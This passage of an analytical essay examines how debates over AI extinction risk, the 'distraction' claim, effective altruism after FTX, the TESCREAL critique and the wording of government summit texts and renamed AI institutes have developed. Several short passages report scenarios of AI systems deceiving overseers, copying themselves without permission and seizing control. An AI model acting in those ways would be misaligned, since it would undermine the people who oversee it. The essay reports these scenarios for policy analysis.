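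Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers made these texts by having ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

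The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value corrects for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
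| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate risks rose, whereas they should have fallen if extinction talk distracted people. Only one rise was statistically significant. The exception is the second study, where participants who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, but would have been clearly significant without it.

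The adjustment deserves some suspicion here because, although researchers use it to avoid reporting flukes as real effects, it also makes it easier to conclude that an effect does not exist. The better reason to doubt the drop is that it did not recur in the larger third study, where the rating rose slightly. Hoes and Gilardi write in the body of the article that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a fairer summary than their title.

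Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. The equal ratings fit Harris's remark that harms to individuals can feel existential, but they could also mean that people give high scores to anything terrible on a ten-point scale. Participants did distinguish between existential and immediate risks, so the public may already separate two ideas that a wider use of "existential" would blur.

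In a statement from the University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Some people who worry about extinction went further. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments show only that a handful of headlines did not consistently lower people's ratings of present harms. Participants had no budget to divide, and they saw the extinction stories as an addition, whereas on a newspaper's front page a story about extinction takes the place of another, perhaps one about a wrongful arrest.

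### Policy, searches and money

Häggström cites two earlier attempts to test the claim. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics. The other, an observational comparison, looked at the attention and money AI ethics received before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Häggström concludes that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of that year, although he warns that other causes could explain the gain.

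The main policy evidence is President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Buolamwini said on WFDD that it was "very encouraging" that the order included protections from algorithmic discrimination. The Bletchley summit is a counterexample, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Its organizers said other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

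Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also increased after the spring. A statistical model designed to separate interest in existential risk from general interest in AI showed little effect on most topics. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about the same amount. The model can't rule out other influences, such as the spread of ChatGPT.

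Funding rose for some organizations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

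AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, for safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sum is large, but the distraction claim also requires that some of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Open Philanthropy might have spent it on something unrelated to AI. AlgorithmWatch's other example, the Alignment Project, is more troubling because the British and Canadian governments back it, and work on discrimination may depend on the same public budgets.

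### What the evidence cannot show about legislators

The distraction claim matters most in government, where the evidence is weakest. According to the paper on the UN's digital compact, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public, whose opinions may have little influence on which bills a committee takes up. One administration addressed both kinds of risk in its executive order, but nobody can know what the order would have contained without the talk of extinction.

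*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

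A better test would be to count the hearings and staff hours that legislative committees gave to discrimination or deepfakes before and after extinction became a common topic, and compare the change with that in committees that never took up extinction. Even a clear drop would not prove that legislators had made a mistake. Whittaker thinks the danger of extinction is a fantasy, so she would consider any time spent on it wasted, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten would want legislators to spend more time on it.

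## Why did "existential risk" and "longtermism" become liabilities?

Much of the early money for work on AI risk came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members had long talked about existential risk and, more recently, longtermism. They had already been arguing for months about whether to use these terms when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in an enormous fraud in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors.

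### The argument before the scandal

In April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander complained, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, that longtermism was taking over the movement's branding. Longtermists often began with the philosophical claim that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people alive today, and argued from there to AI. Alexander thought this was an inefficient way to warn people about something that might kill them. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance of AI that could transform society at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. For anyone under about 50, he wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know."

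Alexander then asked whether longtermists ever reach different conclusions from people who plan carefully for the next hundred years. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose the 1% chance of preventing the war, because the war would also prevent future generations from existing.

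But Alexander admitted he had to rig the example, since nobody can rescue a billion people with certainty. Using more realistic numbers, he calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth as much as saving about 7,000 living people, which the most cost-effective charities could do for $30 million. He thought that anyone with $30 million to spend on existential risk could probably reduce it by much more than one in a million, so the work made sense even to donors who didn't consider the far future.

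He therefore preferred to talk to non-philosophers about existential risk, because they would then argue about whether they were likely to die soon, the question that most needed settling. But his pitch used only one part of the technical definition, which also counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, even if it doesn't kill you and everyone you know.

William MacAskill, a philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* made the case for longtermism that summer, replied in the comments. He pointed out that he was now promoting a weaker claim than the one Alexander had quoted, namely that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority, not *the* key one. He also doubted that anyone could tell which phrase worked better without testing them, and mentioned tests in which "existential risk" did worse than "global catastrophic risk".

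MacAskill mainly objected that campaigners should promote their goals and not just the current means of reaching them. If animal advocates tell people to eat less meat for their health, people may swap beef for chicken, and more animals will die. He thought campaigning on existential risk alone could go wrong in similar ways. People might learn to control AI and then use it to lock in bad values. Others, who cared only about their own lifetimes, might decide that the benefits of AI outweighed a small risk and try to speed it up. If progress in AI slowed, recruits might leave and the campaigners would lose credibility.

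The last of these worries now looks misplaced, because AI has advanced very quickly. The second was a good prediction. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, argues that delaying AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

MacAskill also reported that critics of his book objected to Elon Musk's endorsement of it and to the movement's links with billionaires. He added that many people already hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a "tech bro issue" or a doomsday cult. He reported all this before anyone outside FTX knew about the fraud.

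### How FTX and Washington changed the associations

One of Alexander's examples of longtermist branding was the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money and promised to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". The fund had also paid for work on existential risk, so after FTX collapsed, both terms had an embarrassing link to a man who had taken his customers' deposits.

The fraud also seemed to confirm an older suspicion about longtermism. If a minute reduction in existential risk is worth a hundred million lives, as in Bostrom's calculation, a donor might conclude that stealing to pay for it is justified. Émile Torres, a former longtermist philosopher who is now one of the movement's fiercest critics, has asked what would be "off the table" for people who believe their goal is paradise. This does not show that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way, and he could have committed the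 fraud without any philosophy.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to EA, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Congress often relies on outside fellows, but the story gave opponents of AI regulation a reason to listen for EA vocabulary. If an aide said "x-risk" in a meeting, even if only to name a danger, a lobbyist could now take it as a clue to who paid the aide's salary.

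This effect is plausible, but no survey of legislators or their staff seems to have measured it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a survey summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, only repeats claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. It calls the claims plausible but adds a guess that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's scandals.

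### What surveys found after FTX

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so they did not hold FTX against it. Rethink Priorities (2025), a research organization with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Although 12% claimed to know the term, the researchers estimated from people's explanations of it that only 1% to 2% really did. For longtermism, 5% claimed to have heard of it, compared with 8% for "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Respondents were about as likely to say they had heard of MacAskill or Bostrom as of a fictitious person.

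The scandal hadn't made the movement widely known either. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, which covers polling up to October 2023, puts awareness at about 3%, or 1% by a stricter test, and finds no dramatic rise since May 2022.

Among the few who knew about effective altruism in 2025, between 65% and 70% thought well of it. In *Pulse 2024*, the previous round of the survey, the people who understood it best were more divided, with 51% positive and 38% negative. These percentages are imprecise because they are based on so few people (1% of 5,600 is only 56). In the 2025 survey, people who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of about 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. That gap is consistent with damage from the scandal, but people who have heard of FTX probably also follow the news more closely and may have found other reasons to dislike effective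 altruism.

The damage was much clearer inside the movement. In December 2022 more than 30% of members who answered a survey said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Of 951 who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% became less satisfied and 4% became more satisfied. A year later, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported that average satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10.

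None of these surveys tested whether FTX had damaged the phrase "existential risk". They asked about effective altruism, its leaders and, occasionally, longtermism. They also sampled the general public, students and the movement's own members, whereas whether a term is a political liability depends on what a few thousand aides, officials, journalists and lobbyists think of it. FTX may have discredited the terms among those people without affecting the results of a national poll.

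### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, the researcher whom Google fired in 2020, and Torres gave the suspicion a theory and a name. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for seven ideologies that they believe drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do practically any intellectual task. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, defines them roughly as follows:

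- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely;
- extropianism, the belief that they should settle space and create or become "posthuman" minds;
- singularitarianism, the belief that humans will soon build a superhuman intelligence;
- cosmism, which Brennan considers almost the same as extropianism;
- rationalism, here meaning a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to improve people's reasoning;
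- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose, such as a program that reads X-rays, because they know what it should do. But nobody can properly test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety, according to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Gebru and Torres therefore ask why so many people in the field treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal.

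Gebru and Torres's answer goes back to eugenics, which they divide into two waves, according to Jaiswal's summary of their paper (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, 2025). In the first, Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. In the second, which began in the 1990s, enthusiasts hoped that genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two. Julian Huxley, a biologist and leading British eugenicist, popularized the word in 1957, and Gebru and Torres trace the other six TESCREAL ideologies to transhumanism.

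Gebru and Torres argue that the seven also have much in common today. Many people belong to several of the communities. Members expect AGI to bring either paradise or doom. They attach great importance to IQ, and some have supported Charles Murray, whose work Gebru and Torres regard as scientific racism. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have given the communities tens of billions of dollars.

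Gebru and Torres infer a motive from all this. In an article that Sirius quotes in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres describes a vision of trillions of people living among the stars, and calls superintelligent AGI the "most straightforward way" to achieve it. On this view, people warn about the apocalypse but keep building AGI because they think utopia is worth the risk. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalized people and centralize power.

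If Gebru and Torres are right, "existential risk" is a partisan term. Bostrom's definition gives them some support, since humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe under it by surviving but never reaching technological maturity. People who don't want technological maturity may object that the definition reflects other people's hopes. The objection doesn't apply to extinction, because that would end everyone's hopes.

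The eugenics argument is weaker than the engineering one. People can hold an idea without sharing the prejudices of those who first proposed it, just as they can support birth control even though some of its early advocates were eugenicists. Racist remarks by living members of these communities are better evidence, but mainly about the people who made them. The engineering argument does not depend on that history, because a system that nobody knows how to test is a cause for concern whatever its builders think about IQ.

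### Replies to the critique

Brennan, replying in *Asterisk*, a magazine connected with effective altruism, concedes that the acronym can be useful to outsiders. A medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as voting and free speech, and an outsider in Silicon Valley might likewise notice assumptions its factions share. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to determine the future and think humanity's descendants should spread across the stars.

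But Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who built AGI with today's knowledge would wipe out humanity, so he wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen wants to speed it up. The label "TESCREAList" is therefore no guide to which laws somebody would support. Brennan also knows effective altruists who worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and complains that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. But the paper, according to a digest by Globaia, acknowledges that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to them.

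Brennan responds to criticism over Bankman-Fried by saying that every large social movement includes some people who do evil things, and that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. This fairly answers the charge that their ethics recommends stealing. It is less convincing as a defense of the movement's judgment, since its organizations had accepted Bankman-Fried's money and its leaders had praised his generosity.

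Brennan's most important reply is that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction within 30 years will worry more about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever their views on future generations. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan suggests that a longtermist who took only that risk seriously should consider a temporary ban on airplanes. Longtermists think other dangers are more likely to kill everyone, so they don't campaign for one. Torres rejects longtermism but supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

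This reply works as long as the risk is substantial. Almost any moral theory gives people a reason to act if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a few decades. But if the chance is one in a billion, the case for spending a fortune to reduce it depends heavily on giving moral weight to trillions of people who might never be born. Brennan maintains that no significant number of people in the movement reshape their lives around odds that small.

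Motives still matter when the public cannot check an estimate and has to trust whoever made it. Someone who longs for a posthuman paradise might expect AGI, and the deaths it could cause, sooner than is realistic. The sensible response is to seek the views of people with other backgrounds, such as Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in neural network research and not in effective altruism.

### Do the warnings serve the AI companies?

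Some critics also suspect that warnings of existential risk serve the AI industry's profits. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. American cigarette executives, he writes, decided in December 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

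Kayser-Bril's evidence comes mostly from 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Executives including Musk signed the March letter calling for a pause, but none of them did. In September, seconds after repeating the extinction warning, von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

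Musk is a good example, since he founded an AI company, xAI, the same year he signed the letter. But a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, wrote the letter, and few people at the leading companies signed it, so most of the industry had not agreed to it. The institute listed a stronger draft of the AI Act among the developments that followed the letter. Supporters and critics of extinction warnings therefore claim the warnings had opposite effects on the same law, and both rely mainly on the order of events.

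Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and "pushed ahead" than that they conspired. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* on 7 October 2026, argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. If they do, they may be vain and wrong, but they aren't lying. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related charge about the promise of AGI, describing today's chatbots as brilliant marketing for the idea that much bigger advances are just around the corner. That charge doesn't depend on extinction, since a company could exaggerate its technology without claiming that it might kill people.

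After AI company employees issued new warnings in September 2026, the newsletter Big Technology responded to the charge that such warnings were marketing. Politicians had reacted to the warnings by calling for hearings and pauses in data center construction, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. If the warnings were marketing, the newsletter concluded, they were "a massive failure". It added that the people speaking out had their own incentives, such as book deals, podcast appearances and jobs at lobby groups, although this did not make their warnings false.

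This is a good answer to the claim that employees warn of extinction to sell chatbots, but not to Kayser-Bril's argument, which is about executives and regulation. A chief executive might accept some alarm in exchange for voluntary rules, or for licenses that a small competitor could not afford. A backlash in 2026 also doesn't show what executives hoped for in 2023, because their strategy may have failed.

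Claims about AI and extinction have to be judged on evidence about AI, because evidence of motive cannot settle whether the danger is real. Research on smoking, for example, showed that the cigarette executives were wrong, and they would have been just as wrong if they had sincerely believed in their product.

### Which reasons for dropping the terms are documented?

The best-documented reasons for avoiding "longtermism" come from a memo Claire Zabel wrote in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, and are unrelated to scandal. Zabel led a team at Open Philanthropy that recruited people to work on longtermist causes. She wanted recruiters to emphasize existential risk more, and effective altruism and longtermism less. She published the memo, lightly edited, as *EA and Longtermism* (2023), and said it was not her employer's official position.

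Zabel's reasons were mostly about recruitment. Some talented people found the movement's ideas too utilitarian or too philosophical. "Longtermism" also suggested sustainability and other distant concerns, which was misleading if powerful AI was imminent. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce newcomers to effective altruism while hoping they would end up working on one problem. A single movement also had to accommodate both people who wanted to discuss whether insects are conscious and people in government who needed to look respectable. Some effective altruists who worked on global health or animal welfare felt that the focus on existential risk was hurting their reputations, and Zabel thought separate brands might help.

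Zabel did acknowledge a case for the old approach. A surprisingly large share of the people doing useful work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, and its concern for the global poor made the subject seem less strange. But she thought the gap in public image between effective altruism and existential risk had narrowed a great deal over the previous year and might have disappeared, though her memo does not mention FTX.

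Later changes are harder to explain. Some local and university EA groups have renamed themselves as AI safety groups or chosen neutral names. In March 2025 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement, announced that it would focus on AGI. Many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. They may be distancing themselves from Bankman-Fried, responding to rapid progress in AI, or trying to describe their work more accurately. Members were already uneasy about the labels in 2022, when "Against 'longtermist' as an identity" appeared on their forum in May and "Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement" appeared in August.

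"Existential risk" fared differently from "longtermism" because Alexander and Zabel both recommended it as the replacement. The clearest early example of someone publicly avoiding "existential risk" is the Center for AI Safety's choice of "extinction" for its statement in May 2023, six months after FTX collapsed. The only reason its director gave was that the public deserved to know the stakes, though the center may have wanted to distance itself from effective altruism.

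## Why do governments speak of catastrophe, security and severe risk instead?

Governments have never included the word "extinction" in their joint statements on AI. Von der Leyen and Sunak used it in speeches in 2023, but they didn't need other governments to agree to those. In the texts they had to agree on, governments wrote about catastrophic harm in 2023, severe risks in 2024 and hardly any risks by 2026.

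The British Government Office for Science did use the word "existential" in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, published shortly before the Bletchley summit. The paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from badly controlled future systems, but added that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely.

### The summit texts

In November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable AI models. They didn't specify a number of deaths, so the phrase could cover anything from a long national blackout to human extinction. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a much milder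 description of what Sunak had called "losing control of AI completely" a week earlier.

The word "existential" did come up in the session on rogue AI. Michael Frank of CSIS, a research institute in Washington, quotes the official summary in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Delegates described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and concluded that they "do not present an existential risk". They were judging the models of 2023 and didn't rule out a danger from later ones.

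Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They used "severe" eight times and never "catastrophic". "Severe" is a milder word, but the ministers explained more clearly what they meant by it. They wrote that a model's risks could be severe if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Testers can look for these abilities before anyone gets hurt, whereas "catastrophic harm" describes only the result.

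The ministers hoped to have proposals by the next summit, in France, for the thresholds at which risks become severe. China took part in the Seoul discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

Sixteen AI companies had made their own promises the day before. The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text. Each company promised to set a threshold above which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate". If it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This promise is stronger than anything in the extinction statement, but each company could decide for itself what "severe" meant. The post also expresses regret that the companies wrote nothing about alignment or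 control.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The newsletter Transformer obtained a draft that "barely mentions AI risks", according to its article *Leaked*, and that experts called a wasted opportunity. Fifty-eight countries signed the final version along with the EU and the African Union, Business Standard reported, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

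Both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in its body. One sentence seems to be a softened version of a line from Bletchley, where governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "potential risks". In New Delhi they noted that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects".

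| Text | Who agreed to it | Strongest words about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Company commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies | "severe risks" that would be "intolerable" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Hardly any mention of risks in the leaked draft |
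| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | "potential security aspects" |

None of these texts contains "extinction" or "existential", and the language became milder as AI became more capable. The subject of the summits also changed. Sunak had called his an AI *Safety* Summit, while the organizers in New Delhi chose seven themes that included job skills, energy use and access to computing. Three times as many countries had to agree on the result. The lack of any mention of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that any one government had stopped worrying about it.

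### Systemic risk and human control

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses a different term, "systemic risk", which is familiar from banking, where the failure of one bank can bring down others. The Act applies it to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

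This definition can cover mass discrimination as well as an engineered pandemic, so it largely avoids Harris's objection to "existential". It is also fairly easy to apply, because the law presumes that a model belongs in the top class if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, so nobody has to estimate how likely the model is to kill people. The Act's introduction repeats the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control. European legislators thus covered something close to the danger von der Leyen had described without using her word for it.

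Chinese officials have been more direct about AI escaping human control. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. A Chinese standards committee went further in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which described a future risk that AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Many people who warn of extinction have a similar scenario in mind, but the committee did not say how many people would die.

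Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Governments writing in English have to choose between the two, and two governments changed their choice in 2025.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of the EU and ten countries, including Britain and the United States, called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation" in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). About a year later, neither Britain nor the United States had an institute with "safety" in its name.

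Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after his government refused to sign the Paris statement. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But the government also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and created a new team to study criminal misuse.

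Kyle (2025) gave another reason ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no poll. He said other programs in his department would deal with bias, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from criminals who misuse them. Computing had reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime, which overstated the change, because Kyle had kept the possibility of uncontrolled AI on the agenda.

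Other observers focused more on the institute's new partners. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* saw the renaming as a shift from preventing harm to defending against it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. AI Now saw a move towards using advanced AI in defence, where it thought the technology's own vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

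The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", but he also said commercial AI systems would have to meet national security standards. The center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

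The word "demonstrable" matters because testers can demonstrate that a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, but they can't demonstrate human extinction. They can show a model evading its overseers in an experiment, which is some evidence about loss of control, but not that a future model would escape for good. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with AI systems from adversary countries.

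People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". A statement on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The center kept its task of testing models for dangerous abilities, but Lutnick also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is hard to describe as safety work.

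### Which reasons are stated and which are inferred?

Officials gave reasons for choosing "security" and for dropping "safety" from an institute's name. Kyle cited serious threats, public expectations and economic growth, and Lutnick cited innovation and American competitiveness. Neither explained why governments had kept "extinction" out of their joint texts, so any explanation has to be inferred.

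The most likely reason is the need for consensus. A government that feared rogue AI and one that feared only terrorists could both accept "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley declaration allowed countries to classify risks according to "national circumstances". Frank noticed that the cybersecurity talks seemed limited to non-state actors, although many in Washington saw China as a major threat. He thought an argument between rivals would have been out of place with Chinese delegates in the room. The Seoul ministers likewise wrote about weapons in the hands of non-state actors but not about their own governments' weapons.

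Dangers such as bioterrorism also fall within the work of existing institutions, whereas no ministry is responsible for preventing human extinction. Governments already have treaties on chemical and biological weapons, laboratories that study them and police who look for people seeking them. Kyle's institute could therefore start working with the Home Office straight away.

Legal precision is a weaker explanation. "Catastrophic" and "severe" are not precise until somebody defines them, and "the death of every human" is clearer than both. Regulators do lack a good estimate of the probability of extinction, and a regulator who must defend a decision in court would prefer something measurable. Bareis and colleagues point out that analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, and argue that nobody can prove or disprove the more speculative scenarios about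 AI.

There is even less evidence that governments wanted to distance themselves from effective altruism. Sunak quoted the extinction statement almost a year after FTX collapsed, and none of the summit texts or renaming announcements mentions the movement.

Changes of government explain some of the shifts but not others. Sunak and Biden were in office for both Bletchley and Seoul, so no election in Britain or America caused the move from "catastrophic" to "severe". By February 2025 Labour governed Britain and Donald Trump had returned to the White House. Their governments refused to sign the Paris statement and later dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Labour and the Trump administration disagreed about a great deal, so the fact that both made these choices suggests that party politics was not the only reason. Both governments were also counting on AI for economic growth.

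### What each word signals

A term can also suggest who should deal with a problem and how drastic the response should be. "Extinction" suggests an emergency that would threaten people in every country, so it points towards global limits on AI, which presidents and prime ministers would have to negotiate. The word is therefore awkward for a government that opposes such limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

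A catastrophe, unlike extinction, usually leaves survivors. Emergency planners and insurers use the word, and it suggests preparations such as early warnings, stockpiles and backup systems. These could save many lives in an AI-assisted pandemic, but they would be little use against something that killed everyone.

The word "security" implies an enemy, though there might be none if a company's own model escaped by accident. The word appeals to intelligence agencies and defense ministries, which have money and legal powers, and to politicians who would never support rules for an industry. But the agencies and ministries may keep what they learn secret. The Commerce Department gave CAISI the lead on "unclassified" evaluations, which suggests that other agencies would run the classified ones, and outsiders could not check those results.

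The word "safety" draws attention to the manufacturer. An airline has to maintain its planes even if nobody wants to attack them, and people who hear "AI safety" may expect inspections and licenses for AI too. The word therefore suits supporters of regulation but not Lutnick, whose department called the renamed center "pro-innovation".

These associations do not always hold. Von der Leyen warned of extinction and then praised voluntary rules, while Kyle presented his warning about uncontrolled models as a matter of security. An institution's name is a weaker guide to its policy than what it tests and what it can forbid.

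### "Super intelligence" in late 2026

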